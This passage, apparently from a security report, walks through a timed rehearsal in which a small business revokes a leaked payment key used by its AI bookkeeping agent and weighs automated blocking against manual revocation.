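Pellworth can run a simpler, timed rehearsal. The developer creates a test key at the payment processor, gives it to a copy of the bookkeeping agent, and one morning tells the manager in a message that the key has leaked. The first attempt might go like this.

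| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer sends the message |
| 12 | The manager reads it |
| 16 | She stops the agent |
| 25 | She finishes exporting the logs |
| 58 | She finds the processor's administrator login and revokes the key |
| 61 | The processor rejects the key |
| 75 | She has ended the other sessions |
| 140 | The agent works again with a new key |

The 61 minutes until the processor rejects the key matter most. She spent most of the 33 minutes before she revoked it looking for a login. An inventory column for who can revoke each credential, and on which page, might cut the total to about half an hour.

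How much that helps depends on how quickly someone notices the sign-in. The manager noticed Monday's more than 30 hours after it happened, so saving 33 minutes would have shortened the exposure by less than 2%. If an alert had woken her within a minute, revocation would have taken up nearly all of the exposure time.

GitGuardian urges companies to automate revocation because no person can respond in time to a theft that takes five minutes. That is sound advice for alerts that rarely misfire. Pellworth's proxy could stop forwarding the bookkeeping agent's requests after any suspicious refund, and a false alarm would delay the bookkeeping by a few hours. The block wouldn't stop a thief who had copied the key, because the thief could use it directly with the processor. Somebody would still have to revoke the key at the processor, so the second rehearsal should take place on a day when the manager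 is out of the office, to test whether someone else can do it.
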